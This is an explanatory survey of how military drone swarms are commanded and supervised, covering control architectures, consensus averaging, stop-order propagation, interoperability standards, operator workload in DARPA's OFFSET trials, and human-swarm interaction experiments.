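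In an auction, the aircraft divide tasks among themselves, so the swarm has no leader to lose. When a ground sensor in the wooded valley raises an alarm, each aircraft might bid its flying time to the spot, and the lowest bid wins. If two aircraft cannot exchange messages, each may calculate that it has won, and both will go. A designer can add a pause for human approval. In CODE, a DARPA programme for aircraft with poor communications, the vehicles recommended actions and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or order more information. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the project's manager did not regard CODE as a swarm.

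Local rules can work without messages. Members can watch each other, as fish do, or leave traces in their surroundings for others to find, as termites do when they build. Scharre points out that such a swarm has no messages for an enemy to jam and no single controller that an enemy could seize to take over the whole swarm. He compares it to the paratroopers scattered across Normandy on D-Day. The scattering wrecked the Allies' plan, but the Germans struggled to counter so many small groups. The comparison overstates what robots can do, because the paratroopers knew what the invasion was for and could judge for themselves what would help it.

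The weakness of local rules is that nobody has a general method for predicting the group's behaviour from them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted experts, who disagreed about whether emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable or designers can forecast at least its simpler forms. Before the Perdix test, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones chose their paths in flight, so the planners had to settle for a box of airspace that the swarm would stay inside. The box did not specify what the drones would do there.

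### The dispute over central control

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked their four architectures on resilience, predictability, the operator's influence, speed and technical sophistication, and none came top on all five. Central control was predictable but easy to disable, while ensemble-level control was resilient but hard to predict. Behavioural control partly avoided this trade-off, because its programmed library makes responses more predictable without creating a single point of failure, but it works poorly when a situation calls for something the library lacks. The rankings are based on published work, 21 interviews and a discussion among 15 experts, rather than a test of all four designs on the same mission.

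In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center have since used that work to argue for central control wherever failure could kill people. They reason that a central node can compare the abilities of every vehicle, which helps most in a mixed swarm. It can also give the operator one explanation for the whole plan. They would protect the node with backups that take over automatically, a network with several paths, and some freedom for vehicles to act alone.

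The paper's abstract claims that this arrangement beats the alternatives on every measure, but the paper's own ratings don't support that. Even with the additions, it rates central control "medium" for fault tolerance and robust communications, and decentralised and hybrid designs "high". These ratings are qualitative judgements, not measurements. A central design whose vehicles can act alone is also close to being a hybrid, and the paper rates hybrids low for ease of human involvement. The argument for one clear point of authority is still good, particularly when somebody will have to explain the swarm's actions afterwards.

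They also distinguish three kinds of supervision. A person can watch continuously and intervene, review the swarm's actions from time to time, or set limits before it starts. They think decentralised swarms suit only periodic review and limits set beforehand, and that requiring approval for each decision becomes "virtually impossible". Judging by CODE, this claim seems too strong for vehicles that negotiate a plan and can wait for an answer. It is more convincing for a flock that reacts several times a second.

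Sources also disagree about which designs are fast, mostly because they time different things. A swarm following local rules can dodge an obstacle as quickly as one member can react, but it may need many rounds of adjustment to find a good overall plan. A central planner with good links can compute one at once. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich add that giving a decentralised swarm a new purpose can mean changing the rules in every member. Scharre prefers a swarm that plans centrally when it has the bandwidth and switches to local decisions when it does not. That seems sensible, but the operator would need to know when the swarm had switched, because an order to the central planner would no longer have the same effect.

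### Averaging without a leader

Members without a leader can still arrive at a common estimate by *consensus averaging*. Each drone repeatedly compares its number with those of its neighbours and moves part of the way towards them. If xᵢ(k) is drone i's estimate after k rounds, the rule is

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)],

where the sum runs over the neighbours j that drone i can exchange messages with, and ε is the step size.

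Suppose four drones in a line estimate how far a person is past a bridge, and get 10, 12, 14 and 20 metres. Each can communicate only with the drones next to it. With a step of 0.25, the third drone adds a quarter of (12 − 14) + (20 − 14) = 4 to its estimate and moves from 14 to 15. The others do the same calculation at the same time:

| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
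| Start | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 12 | 15 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 10.875 | 12.375 | 15.125 | 17.625 |
| 10 | 13.05 | 13.61 | 14.39 | 14.95 |

In each exchange, one drone's estimate rises by as much as its neighbour's falls, so the total stays at 56 and the estimates converge on the average, 14. All four come within 0.1 metres of it after 25 rounds. A larger step can speed up convergence, but too large a step makes the estimates overshoot. With a step of 1, the third drone's estimate would go from 14 to 18, then to 8, then to 28.

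If the link between the second and third drones is cut before the first round, the left pair settles on 11 and the right pair on 17. An operator in contact with both pairs receives two position estimates and may reasonably conclude that there are two people six metres apart. An operator in contact with only one pair may be worse off, because that pair's drones report the same position and nothing in their data shows the split. If the link returns and the person has not moved, all four drones will resume converging on 14.

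The drones can also agree on a wrong estimate. The plain average gives a drone with a bad compass as much weight as one with a good compass. If a software fault made one drone keep sending 20 without ever updating, all the others would eventually move to 20.

### Counting one measurement twice

EuroSWARM's tracking filter gave more weight to more certain estimates. To make this possible, each drone has to send its estimate along with a *variance*, which measures the expected squared error. Two independent measurements with variances P₁ and P₂ have a combined variance P, where 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. For example, two measurements of variance 4 have a combined variance of 2.

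A problem arises when the two are the same measurement. Suppose one drone measures the person's position with variance 4 and sends the result to two neighbours, and both forward it to a fourth drone. If the fourth drone treats the messages as independent, it calculates a variance of 2, although no drone has made a second observation. This error is called *double counting*. Networks with several paths are more robust against broken links, but they also create more opportunities for double counting.

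False confidence then makes the drone give new evidence too little weight. Suppose the repeated measurement put the person at 10 metres, and a new, independent one with variance 4 puts them at 16. The two should get equal weight, which would put the person at 13. The drone that has double counted gives the old measurement twice the weight of the new one and gets 12. If the old measurement keeps circulating and being counted again, later measurements will have less and less effect.

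One remedy is to label every measurement so that drones can discard repeats. This works until a drone merges several measurements and forwards only the result. *Covariance intersection* avoids the problem without needing to know where the estimates came from. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariance matrices P₁ and P₂, which extend variance to several dimensions, it uses

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

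x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂],

with ω between 0 and 1. The software usually chooses the ω that makes the resulting uncertainty smallest. In the example, both variances are 4, so every choice of ω gives 1/P = 1/4. The variance stays at 4, as it should.

The method never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, provided that the original variances did not understate the error in each measurement. However, it can overstate the uncertainty. Two independent measurements of variance 4 would also stay at 4, when the correct answer is 2. The method does better when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one camera has a variance of 1 from east to west and 16 from north to south, and another camera has the reverse. With ω = ½, the combined variance is about 1.9 in both directions. This is far below 16, though ordinary fusion of independent measurements would give about 0.9. A designer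 has to decide whether losing some precision is worse than sending an operator a position that looks more certain than it is.

### Communications as part of command

Armed forces often group communications with command and control, as in "command, control and communications", because an order that doesn't arrive has no effect. A relay is a vehicle that passes messages on, for instance from a hilltop to aircraft in the next valley. In a mesh network, any member can act as a relay and messages can take several routes.

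If the first and fourth drones in the line could also exchange messages, the line would become a ring. One broken link would no longer split it, and with the same step the drones would come within 0.1 metres of the average in six rounds instead of 25. But every link in a mesh network adds radio traffic, and a vehicle holding position as a relay may be unable to do its sensing job. Having several routes also gives little protection if they all cross the same jammed area.

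Jamming drowns out radio signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that wireless methods that work in a laboratory are vulnerable to both in war, as are navigation systems that depend on satellites or radio beacons. Links also fail without enemy interference, as they did in US field trials. Young and Kott note that transmitting can give away a robot's position. They suggest that robots open a radio link only when they can see each other, which would save energy and reduce this risk.

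### When a vehicle loses contact

*Lost-link behaviour* is what a vehicle is programmed to do when it can no longer reach its operator or the rest of the swarm. It might return home, land, circle, continue its task, or go back to where it last had contact. The operator chooses the behaviour in advance, so it is in effect an order that applies once the link is lost.

No single response to lost contact suits every mission. If the aircraft over the valley return home, the operator knows where to expect them, but a jammer could end surveillance of the valley and send every aircraft back to the same landing site at once. If they carry on, surveillance continues, but nobody can signal to them that the people below are friendly soldiers.

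Young and Kott suggest planning for routine loss of contact, because robots guarding a building will often be on different floors with no signal between them. When they do have contact, they should share what each will patrol, in what order, and where and when they are likely to be in touch again. Their route planning should also favour places where messages are more likely to get through.

It also matters which link has failed. In a scenario published in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, jamming cuts a swarm off from its human operators, but the vehicles keep their shared picture up to date over short-range links. The scenario presents this as a strength, and it does help the swarm finish its mission, but it also means the swarm can be working normally when nobody is able to correct it. A vehicle that checks only whether it can reach its neighbours would not detect this loss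 of contact, so its software needs a separate test for contact with a person.

### How a stop order spreads

A stop order has to spread differently from an estimate. If four drones averaged one "stop" (1) with three "continue" (0), they would settle on 0.25. Each drone instead has to obey the order as soon as it arrives and pass it on to its neighbours. It must also check that the order came from the operator, because a forged order would otherwise spread the same way.

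In the earlier example of four drones in a line, the operator can contact only the first. If each hop takes a second, the fourth drone gets the order to stop after four seconds, having flown 60 metres at 15 metres per second. If each hop has a 90% chance of success and the message is not repeated, the order has only a 66% chance of reaching the last drone. Allowing three independent tries per hop raises this to more than 99% but adds some delay. Repeating the message doesn't help if a link is completely down. If the link between the second and third drones is cut, the first two stop and the other two continue.

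The operator may not know which drones have stopped, because confirmations travel back over the same links that carried the order. If a drone doesn't reply, the order may never have arrived or the reply may have been lost. A useful display would therefore distinguish "stopped" from "no reply".

A timer can limit how long a drone acts out of contact with its operator. Each drone gets permission to continue for, say, 30 seconds, and stops unless the operator renews it. A shorter timer stops an unreachable drone sooner, but makes it easier for brief interference to halt the mission. Vehicles in a mixed swarm also stop in different ways. A rover can stand still and a quadcopter can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying or land. These limitations matter most when the swarm carries weapons, because it is disputed whether a stop order gives sufficient control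 over an armed swarm at all.

### Common standards and the INTERACT project

A vehicle can't follow an order it receives if its software can't interpret it. Manufacturers have tended to use their own standards, which ties a drone to its maker's control station. INTERACT, an EU-funded project, set out to fix this for military vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. It had 19 participants from 11 countries and was led by Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB research institute, according to the European Defence Agency's *INTERoperability Standards for Unmanned Armed ForCes SysTems (INTERACT)* (2021). The project received €1.5 million.

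In *Interoperability of armed forces unmanned systems*, Müller, Segor and colleagues chose to extend STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling unmanned aircraft that European forces already use widely. The standard covers one aircraft at a time and only radar, optical and infrared sensors, so they proposed extra message fields for other vehicles, for teams, and for sensors such as sonar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They rejected JAUS, a standard that grew out of ground robotics, partly because it lacked a simple command to point a sensor at a given place.

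The proposed control station also records separately who owns a vehicle, who controls it and who may view its sensor data. An operator at one station can therefore watch video from an aircraft flown from another, or ask to take over its camera. In one example, two aircraft search an area of sea, one detects a fishing boat, and an unmanned vessel goes to inspect it, all under one operator. The shared map shows how old its information is. If the swarm splits, this could be the operator's first sign that half of the map has stopped updating.

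Handing a vehicle from one control station to another is risky because operators at both stations might believe they control it, or neither might. The trade publication defence-industry.eu reports that INTERACT tested handovers, including transfers to an allied country's station, in a tabletop exercise in March 2023. The European Defence Agency said the exercise showed that the project's recommendations were reliable, but a small simulation with live players is weak evidence for that. It can expose a missing step in a procedure but can't show how a handover copes with a failing radio link. The project produced a roadmap towards a standard, and in *Interoperability Open Architecture of Unmanned Systems*, Müller, Driessen and colleagues left a demonstration of the complete architecture to future work.

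Work on STANAG 4817, a NATO standard for several kinds of vehicle, stopped during INTERACT but has since resumed. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025) describes a trial in the Baltic in June 2025, in which unmanned vessels used the standard's message formats to report their positions and contacts to NATO's shared maritime picture. *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* (2026), from NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, still described the standard as a draft in March 2026. CMRE reports that its network linked more than 200 vehicles and sensors at one NATO exercise and supported control links that followed the draft. This is much stronger evidence than a tabletop exercise that machines from different makers can share a picture. It does not show that they can divide up work among themselves, and a common message format does not determine which of them should make the decisions.

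## How many robots can one person supervise?

A shared message format lets one control station reach many vehicles, but the person sitting at it has only so much time. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can run at once without performance falling below a set level. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the standard formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

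*Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below the set level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator spends on the robot at each turn. If a robot can work unattended for 60 seconds and takes 10 seconds to instruct, the operator can instruct six others before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 7.

That figure assumes the robots need help one at a time. If all seven need help at once, the last one waits a minute. The figure also depends on the accepted level of performance, because a lower standard lengthens neglect time and raises the fan-out without making the operator more capable.

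The formula is for identical robots but is easy to extend to a mixed swarm. Each robot takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. A quadcopter with the times above takes one seventh. A parked ground vehicle that needs a 10-second check after every ten minutes unattended takes one sixty-first. The number of vehicles one person can supervise therefore means little unless their types are given. An operator with five of these quadcopters could add two more, for a total of seven vehicles, or 17 ground vehicles, for a total of 22.

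### One order for many robots

*Command complexity* describes how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If every robot works alone and takes its own orders, doubling the number of robots doubles the effort, which computer scientists write as O(n) for n robots. Effort grows faster if the robots must work closely together and the operator has to coordinate them by hand. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners while the operator switches between them to keep it straight.

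The operator's effort grows much more slowly if one order can task a group. Suppose a 10-second order sends ten aircraft to search a field, and the operator can then ignore the group for 60 seconds. The formula now gives seven groups, or 70 aircraft. If planning software could turn a single order into a plan for any number of robots, effort would approach O(1), meaning it would not grow with the number of robots.

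Some robots will still need individual help. If each robot needs 30 seconds of help every half hour, 60 robots will take up all of the operator's time, no matter how efficient the group commands are. Larger swarms therefore need robots that rarely get stuck as well as good group commands.

The older estimates come from operators who handled robots mostly one at a time. Taranta and colleagues cite a 2007 finding that operators without route-planning and obstacle-avoidance software could not supervise more than a few aircraft, and a 2009 estimate of eight to twelve robots. Twelve was still demanding in *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), in which Swamy, Reddy and colleagues asked twelve people to manage twelve simulated robots each. The robots crossed a hazardous video-game world, and a user could control only one at a time. The researchers trained software on the choices people made with a few robots,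 then used it to choose which of the twelve the user would control. People did significantly better with this help. Part of an operator's work is finding the robot that needs attention, and that gets harder as the swarm grows.

### The swarm at Fort Campbell

The most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), DARPA's programme on swarms in cities. Its manager, Timothy Chung, had earlier worked on the Naval Postgraduate School's flight of 50 aircraft under two operators. OFFSET held six field exercises in mock towns at military training sites, and two teams built separate systems for them. Raytheon BBN led one, CCAST, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Northrop Grumman led the other.

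*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines CCAST's operators at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. All three researchers worked for organisations that had helped build the system.

CCAST used wheeled rovers and four models of quadcopter, all small commercial machines that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They had different cameras and computers, and only some could work indoors. The quadcopters flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. When one ran low, another could take over its task automatically, but people had to change the batteries.

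*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) lists three other main parts of the system: a mission planner, an operator's interface and a dispatcher. The dispatcher, a central program, turned the operator's orders into instructions for vehicles. Each order was a ready-made *tactic*, such as surveying the outside of a building. The operator could name the vehicles or let the dispatcher choose suitable ones nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes.

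The CCAST vehicles communicated with the dispatcher over LTE, the technology behind 4G mobile phones, and lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station. Taranta and colleagues point out that two neighbouring vehicles could not exchange messages unless both were connected to the base station, which made collisions more likely. Northrop Grumman's team used a mesh network instead of LTE.

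The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked in a room with no view of the swarm. A virtual-reality headset showed the mock town as a three-dimensional model. Vehicles carrying out the same tactic appeared as one group, and the operator could point a hand controller at any vehicle to check its battery, equipment and current task.

The team wrote a mission plan and tested it in simulation beforehand, and the operator then released it in phases. In a typical plan, the robots first surveyed buildings for information, then used it to find an important target, and finally tried to secure that target. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the operator to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

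### How the researchers measured workload

Two members of the development team took turns as operator. Both had worked on the project since October 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The operator on shift wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these signals to estimate the operator's mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the operator to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

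The operators could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers had no measurement of visual workload. They filled this gap, and some gaps in the speech data, with average values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The overall score was

W = 100 × (R + M) / 70.4,

where R combines the types of workload they measured, M is the average value for the missing ones, and 70.4 is the highest workload in the model. A score of 25 or less counted as underload and 60 or more as overload.

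Because M was a fixed average, a sudden rise in visual workload could not raise the score. This is a serious weakness in a study of an operator watching dozens of moving vehicles. Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a primary source of workload, and one of the operators gave it more weight than anything else.

A fixed average can also hide underload, when a person has so little to do that their attention may drift. The study recorded no underload, even though one operator was waiting with nothing to do at 14:20 on 18 November. The score then was 36, well inside the normal range.

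Other errors could have pushed scores up. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which the software can misclassify as physical effort. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Operators rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the software's estimates averaged about 47. With errors in both directions, the scores are better evidence of when workload rose than of how much of the time an operator was overloaded.

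### What overloaded the operators

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2%. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

The table below covers four of the twelve shifts. "Briefed" vehicles are real machines the team planned to have ready, and "deployed" vehicles are those the operator sent out. Simulated vehicles existed only in software, but the operator commanded them in the same way.

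| Shift | Real vehicles briefed | Simulated vehicles | Vehicles deployed | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | Simulated only | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 91 | 30, added later | 74 real in the first 35 minutes; 103 once simulated ones joined | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 118, later 81 | 30 to 125 | Mostly simulated until 13:30 | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
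| 18 Nov, 13:30 | 140 | 50, added later | 110, by two operators | 0 of 1,046, for one of the two |

Overload did not rise and fall with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came when one operator ran 26 simulated vehicles, but the other operator ran a swarm of the same size later that day without any overload.

The shift on 17 November helps explain the causes. Gusts reached 28 miles per hour, and the LTE network failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half. After each network restart, the team also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. The longest overload in the study lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It began at 12:44, when the team was switching to just 30 simulated vehicles and the operator was trying to give orders through a system that kept failing. About half an hour later, the same operator had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and the scores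 mostly stayed in the normal range.

At 13:31 the operator launched real vehicles, but the display was not receiving their positions. Some of the quadcopters began to fall almost at once, probably because the wind had tilted them beyond their limits. The operator had to restore the position data before trying to order the rest of that model home at 13:37.

Real machines also got in each other's way when the team tried to launch everything it had as quickly as possible on 16 November, with visitors watching. The operator stepped in earlier than usual to clear the many vehicles that were blocked. In the 35 minutes of the visit, 16% of the estimates indicated overload, compared with less than 5% afterwards. The longest overload of the day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the operator was working out how many vehicles were still active and how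 many aircraft needed new batteries.

Simulated vehicles can't block each other and always carry out their orders, so they increase a swarm's size more than the work of running it. They did cause one problem when the dispatcher assigned real and simulated vehicles to the same job. In one shift, an operator had to select only the simulated aircraft by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew outside.

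That operator felt "red lined" when the dispatcher chose vehicles unreliably and the operator had to pick them by hand for every tactic. Picking vehicles by hand returned command complexity to O(n). The same operator said "We were flying blind" about giving orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute old. Both operators also said talking to teammates added to their workload.

These cases suggest that one person can run a large swarm fairly comfortably while the automation works, but can be overloaded by a much smaller one when the automation fails. An average over a whole shift hides this difference, which matters in war because an enemy would try to make the network fail when the operator was busiest.

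### What "one person" and "100 robots" mean

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" On 16 November one operator deployed 103 different vehicles. That shift had only 30 simulated vehicles, so at least 73 of the 103 were real. They were not all active at once, because aircraft kept returning for new batteries and the scenario knocked many vehicles out. Two operators ran the largest real swarm, on 18 November, and divided the town between them.

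Oregon State University reports that the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. But in the largest of the three shifts that Adams and colleagues analyse in detail, on 18 November, the two operators together deployed 110.

Taranta and colleagues report that in November 2021 one user on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But a ratio of 174 to one counts only the operator and leaves out the rest of the team, which had divided itself into five roles based on how much one person could handle without being overloaded. A commander made the mission plan and changed it as events unfolded, and the operator turned it into orders for the swarm. An engineer watched the network and dealt with faulty vehicles. An operations officer and support staff prepared, launched and recovered the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for support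 staff to fall as the technology matures.

CCAST's operators had similar help. Other people set up the dispatcher, changed batteries and watched for danger. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive aircraft knocked out in the scenario. Another teammate told the operator which building to survey next. The trials therefore showed that one person could give orders to a very large swarm, an advance on twelve robots, but not how many people it takes to keep the swarm working.

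The study was also limited as a test of fan-out because it had only two operators, both of whom had spent four years developing the system. It therefore can't show how an ordinary soldier would cope after a short course. The missions, weather and equipment also changed from shift to shift. Because the researchers never gave the same task to swarms of different sizes, they could not find the size at which performance would become unacceptable.

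The swarm did not have to recognise people either, because DARPA used printed tags, which a camera could read like barcodes, to represent hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and pieces of intelligence. When a camera read a tag, software looked up its number and put the matching symbol on the operator's display. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a vehicle, or that vehicles could neutralise by getting close enough. Sometimes it took several vehicles together to neutralise one.

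Nobody had to judge whether a person was armed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that workload might rise if the software misidentified things, or if the operator had to interpret its confidence level. They also expect live video to add work. In earlier exercises, the team had found video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connections unreliable. The results therefore cover the workload of directing a swarm but not of judging whom to attack, which would take up more of the operator's time.

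### Newer operator studies

Later research has studied parts of the problem under more controlled conditions. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a swarm grows or shrinks, as it did constantly at Fort Campbell when vehicles ran low on power, dropped out or came back after a restart.

Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a screen. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, whose size changed by no more than two drones from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

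After a small change in swarm size, workload depended partly on the size of the previous swarm. A swarm of ten drones tended to feel no harder, and sometimes easier, after a swarm of eight, but as hard or harder after a swarm of twelve. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually, while some of the strain of a larger swarm persists after a small decrease. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number of drones changed by eight, the difference in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

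The researchers in effect advise adding robots a few at a time and, where possible, removing them in larger batches. This is worth trying in training, but the effects were modest, and in a real mission faults or enemy fire may determine when robots leave. Software could also do the job of spotting missing drones. Hunt and colleagues note that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They also warn against looking for a universal limit on swarm size, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves.

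A different approach is to let one person steer the whole swarm as a single body. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), robots move as if they were a fluid pushed by the user's hand. Seventeen people used virtual reality to guide a swarm past obstacles and move an object. They were faster and more reliable than with an existing method, and they reported a lower workload. In principle, the user makes the same hand movements for 1,000 robots as for 16, which would bring command complexity close to O(1). The researchers used 16 robots in the technical evaluation and never varied the number, so this is untested. The method suits a swarm doing one job in one place. A swarm watching four sides of a camp would have to be split into several fluid bodies, and an operator using both hands could steer at most two at once.

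### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

According to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone today typically needs at least one trained operator to control it remotely in all but the most basic tasks. The US military is trying to change this with the planned Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would let one service member without special training command a whole group of drones by text or voice.

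The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, launched a prize challenge on 13 January 2026 for software that translates a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for machines. The awards total up to $100 million (DIU 2026). The software must work with vehicles from different makers. Companies have to pass a series of increasingly difficult "sprints", and those that fail one drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted operators to state the intended effect and its limits, timing and priorities, instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

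This goes further than CCAST's dispatcher, which chose vehicles but needed the operator to pick a tactic from a menu. Plain language could shorten interaction time, but only if the software usually understands the order correctly, because correcting a misunderstood order could take longer than using a menu. Speech would also compete with radio traffic, and CCAST's operators had already named talking to teammates as a source of workload. Donovan said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Meeting that requirement could take more of the operator's time than giving the order.

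Newsroom America reports that, in the Department of War's November announcement of progress on the software, Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser said the department and industry were building capabilities that "cut operator workload". Strasiser is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which is setting up Autonomous Warfare Command. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a plan to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that troops can use at scale. That is a reasonable goal for a military that needs equipment quickly, but it gives nobody a particular reason to find out how operators cope when the network fails.

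The November announcement did not give the number of vehicles one person had controlled or any measurement of workload. The department says it will publish the results when the challenge is complete. To support the claim about workload, the results would need to cover operators who did not build the software, include time spent recovering from faults, and count everyone else who kept the vehicles running.

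## What can the operator understand and change?

The number of vehicles is a poor measure of supervision, because a person can be in charge of 100 vehicles without knowing what the vehicles are doing or being able to change it. The person's job, what they can see, and how the swarm responds to their orders matter more.

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes five roles that people can have around robots. A supervisor compares the situation with the mission's objectives and changes the plan if necessary. An operator, in a narrower sense than usual, controls individual actions such as a vehicle's movements. A teammate works alongside the robots and can give them orders, but doesn't change the overall goal. A mechanic repairs or adjusts the machines. A bystander has no part in the mission, but the robots still have to avoid hitting them.

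Operators can change roles within minutes. CCAST's operators at Fort Campbell mostly supervised, but they had to pick vehicles by hand when the dispatcher chose them unreliably. Hussein and Abbass conclude from earlier experiments that people do better at supervising than at controlling low-level actions.

### Ways to steer a swarm

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes four ways to influence a swarm. The most familiar is to select some of the robots and choose a behaviour for them from a prepared list, as players do in strategy games. This allows precise control, but the operator has to know where the robots are.

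The operator can instead change a number in the rules that the robots follow, such as the distance they keep from each other. Over the wooded valley, a larger distance would spread the aircraft out to search and a smaller one would gather them. One order is enough for any number of aircraft, but its effect is hard to foresee because it depends heavily on how the aircraft already behave.

A third way is to drive one robot, the leader, while the others follow. This takes continuous attention, and Kolling (2017) warns that controlling a single robot can disturb the coordination of the rest. Kolling also cites an experiment that compared leaders with "predators", robots from which the others flee. Leaders were better at moving a flock as a whole, while predators could split it.

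Finally, the operator can mark the map and let robots respond when they reach the marked area. In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues (2022) built a touchscreen on which a player paints areas that attract or repel robots. Each robot steers so that the time the swarm spends in each place comes to match the painting. Groups of 6, 12 and 24 virtual robots all settled into the painted patterns, and the last painting still applies when members join or drop out. That would suit a swarm whose members keep leaving to recharge, though the test was a computer game.

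An interface can combine several methods. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), ten people reported a lower mental load when they could direct both the robots and the object the robots were handling. But *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) points out that most such research assumes the operator can program or communicate with the swarm's members. This assumption fails for the wild animals that paper studies, and it fails in much the same way for a jammed drone.

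### When an order makes things worse

Kolling and colleagues tested how well people steer simulated robots by hand. Thirty-two people, mostly students, directed the robots to collect information from "persons" who appeared at random on a map. Each person was worth up to 50 points, and this value fell while no robot was close enough to collect the points. After 25 minutes of training, the participants played seven five-minute missions. Some selected groups of robots and chose a behaviour for them, while others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot within range.

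The researchers also ran the missions with no human input. In the simplest version the robots wandered at random, which is what they would do if the operator gave no orders. Other versions used programs written for the task. The table shows the share of available information that swarms of 100 robots collected:

| Map | Person selecting groups | Person placing beacons | Random wandering | Best program |
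|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35% | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| Mixed, with no map in advance | 37% | 34% | 35% | 61% |

On open ground, the participants would have done better by giving no orders. On the three hardest maps, their scores did not differ significantly from those of random wandering. Hussein and Abbass cite the experiment as evidence that people adapt better than programs to unstructured surroundings. The participants' scores fell less than the programs' when obstacles appeared, but the best program still beat them on every map.

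Larger swarms were harder for people to control. Each robot in a larger swarm had weaker sensors, so that the swarms' total ability stayed about the same. People who selected groups of robots collected 37% of the information with 50 robots and 31% with 200, while the best program collected about 50% at both sizes. People did not give more orders to the larger swarms, but each order affected more robots, so their control became less precise.

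The comparison favoured the programs because their robots could be sent to nearby information automatically, and the participants' robots couldn't. Practice also mattered, as one of the interface's developers collected 72% on open ground, close to the best program. Nobody had to judge whether a target was real, which Kolling and colleagues acknowledge is still a person's job in most realistic missions. The experiment is strong evidence against having novices move robots by hand, but it doesn't show that a swarm needs no supervisor.

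A badly timed order can also do harm. A swarm's performance may improve for a while when the operator neglects it, whereas fan-out calculations assume that a robot's performance falls the longer it is neglected. If the operator orders a swarm to turn left while it is passing a hill on both sides, half of it may turn into the slope. If the operator waits until the two halves have rejoined, the whole swarm can turn together. Researchers call this benefit of waiting *neglect benevolence*.

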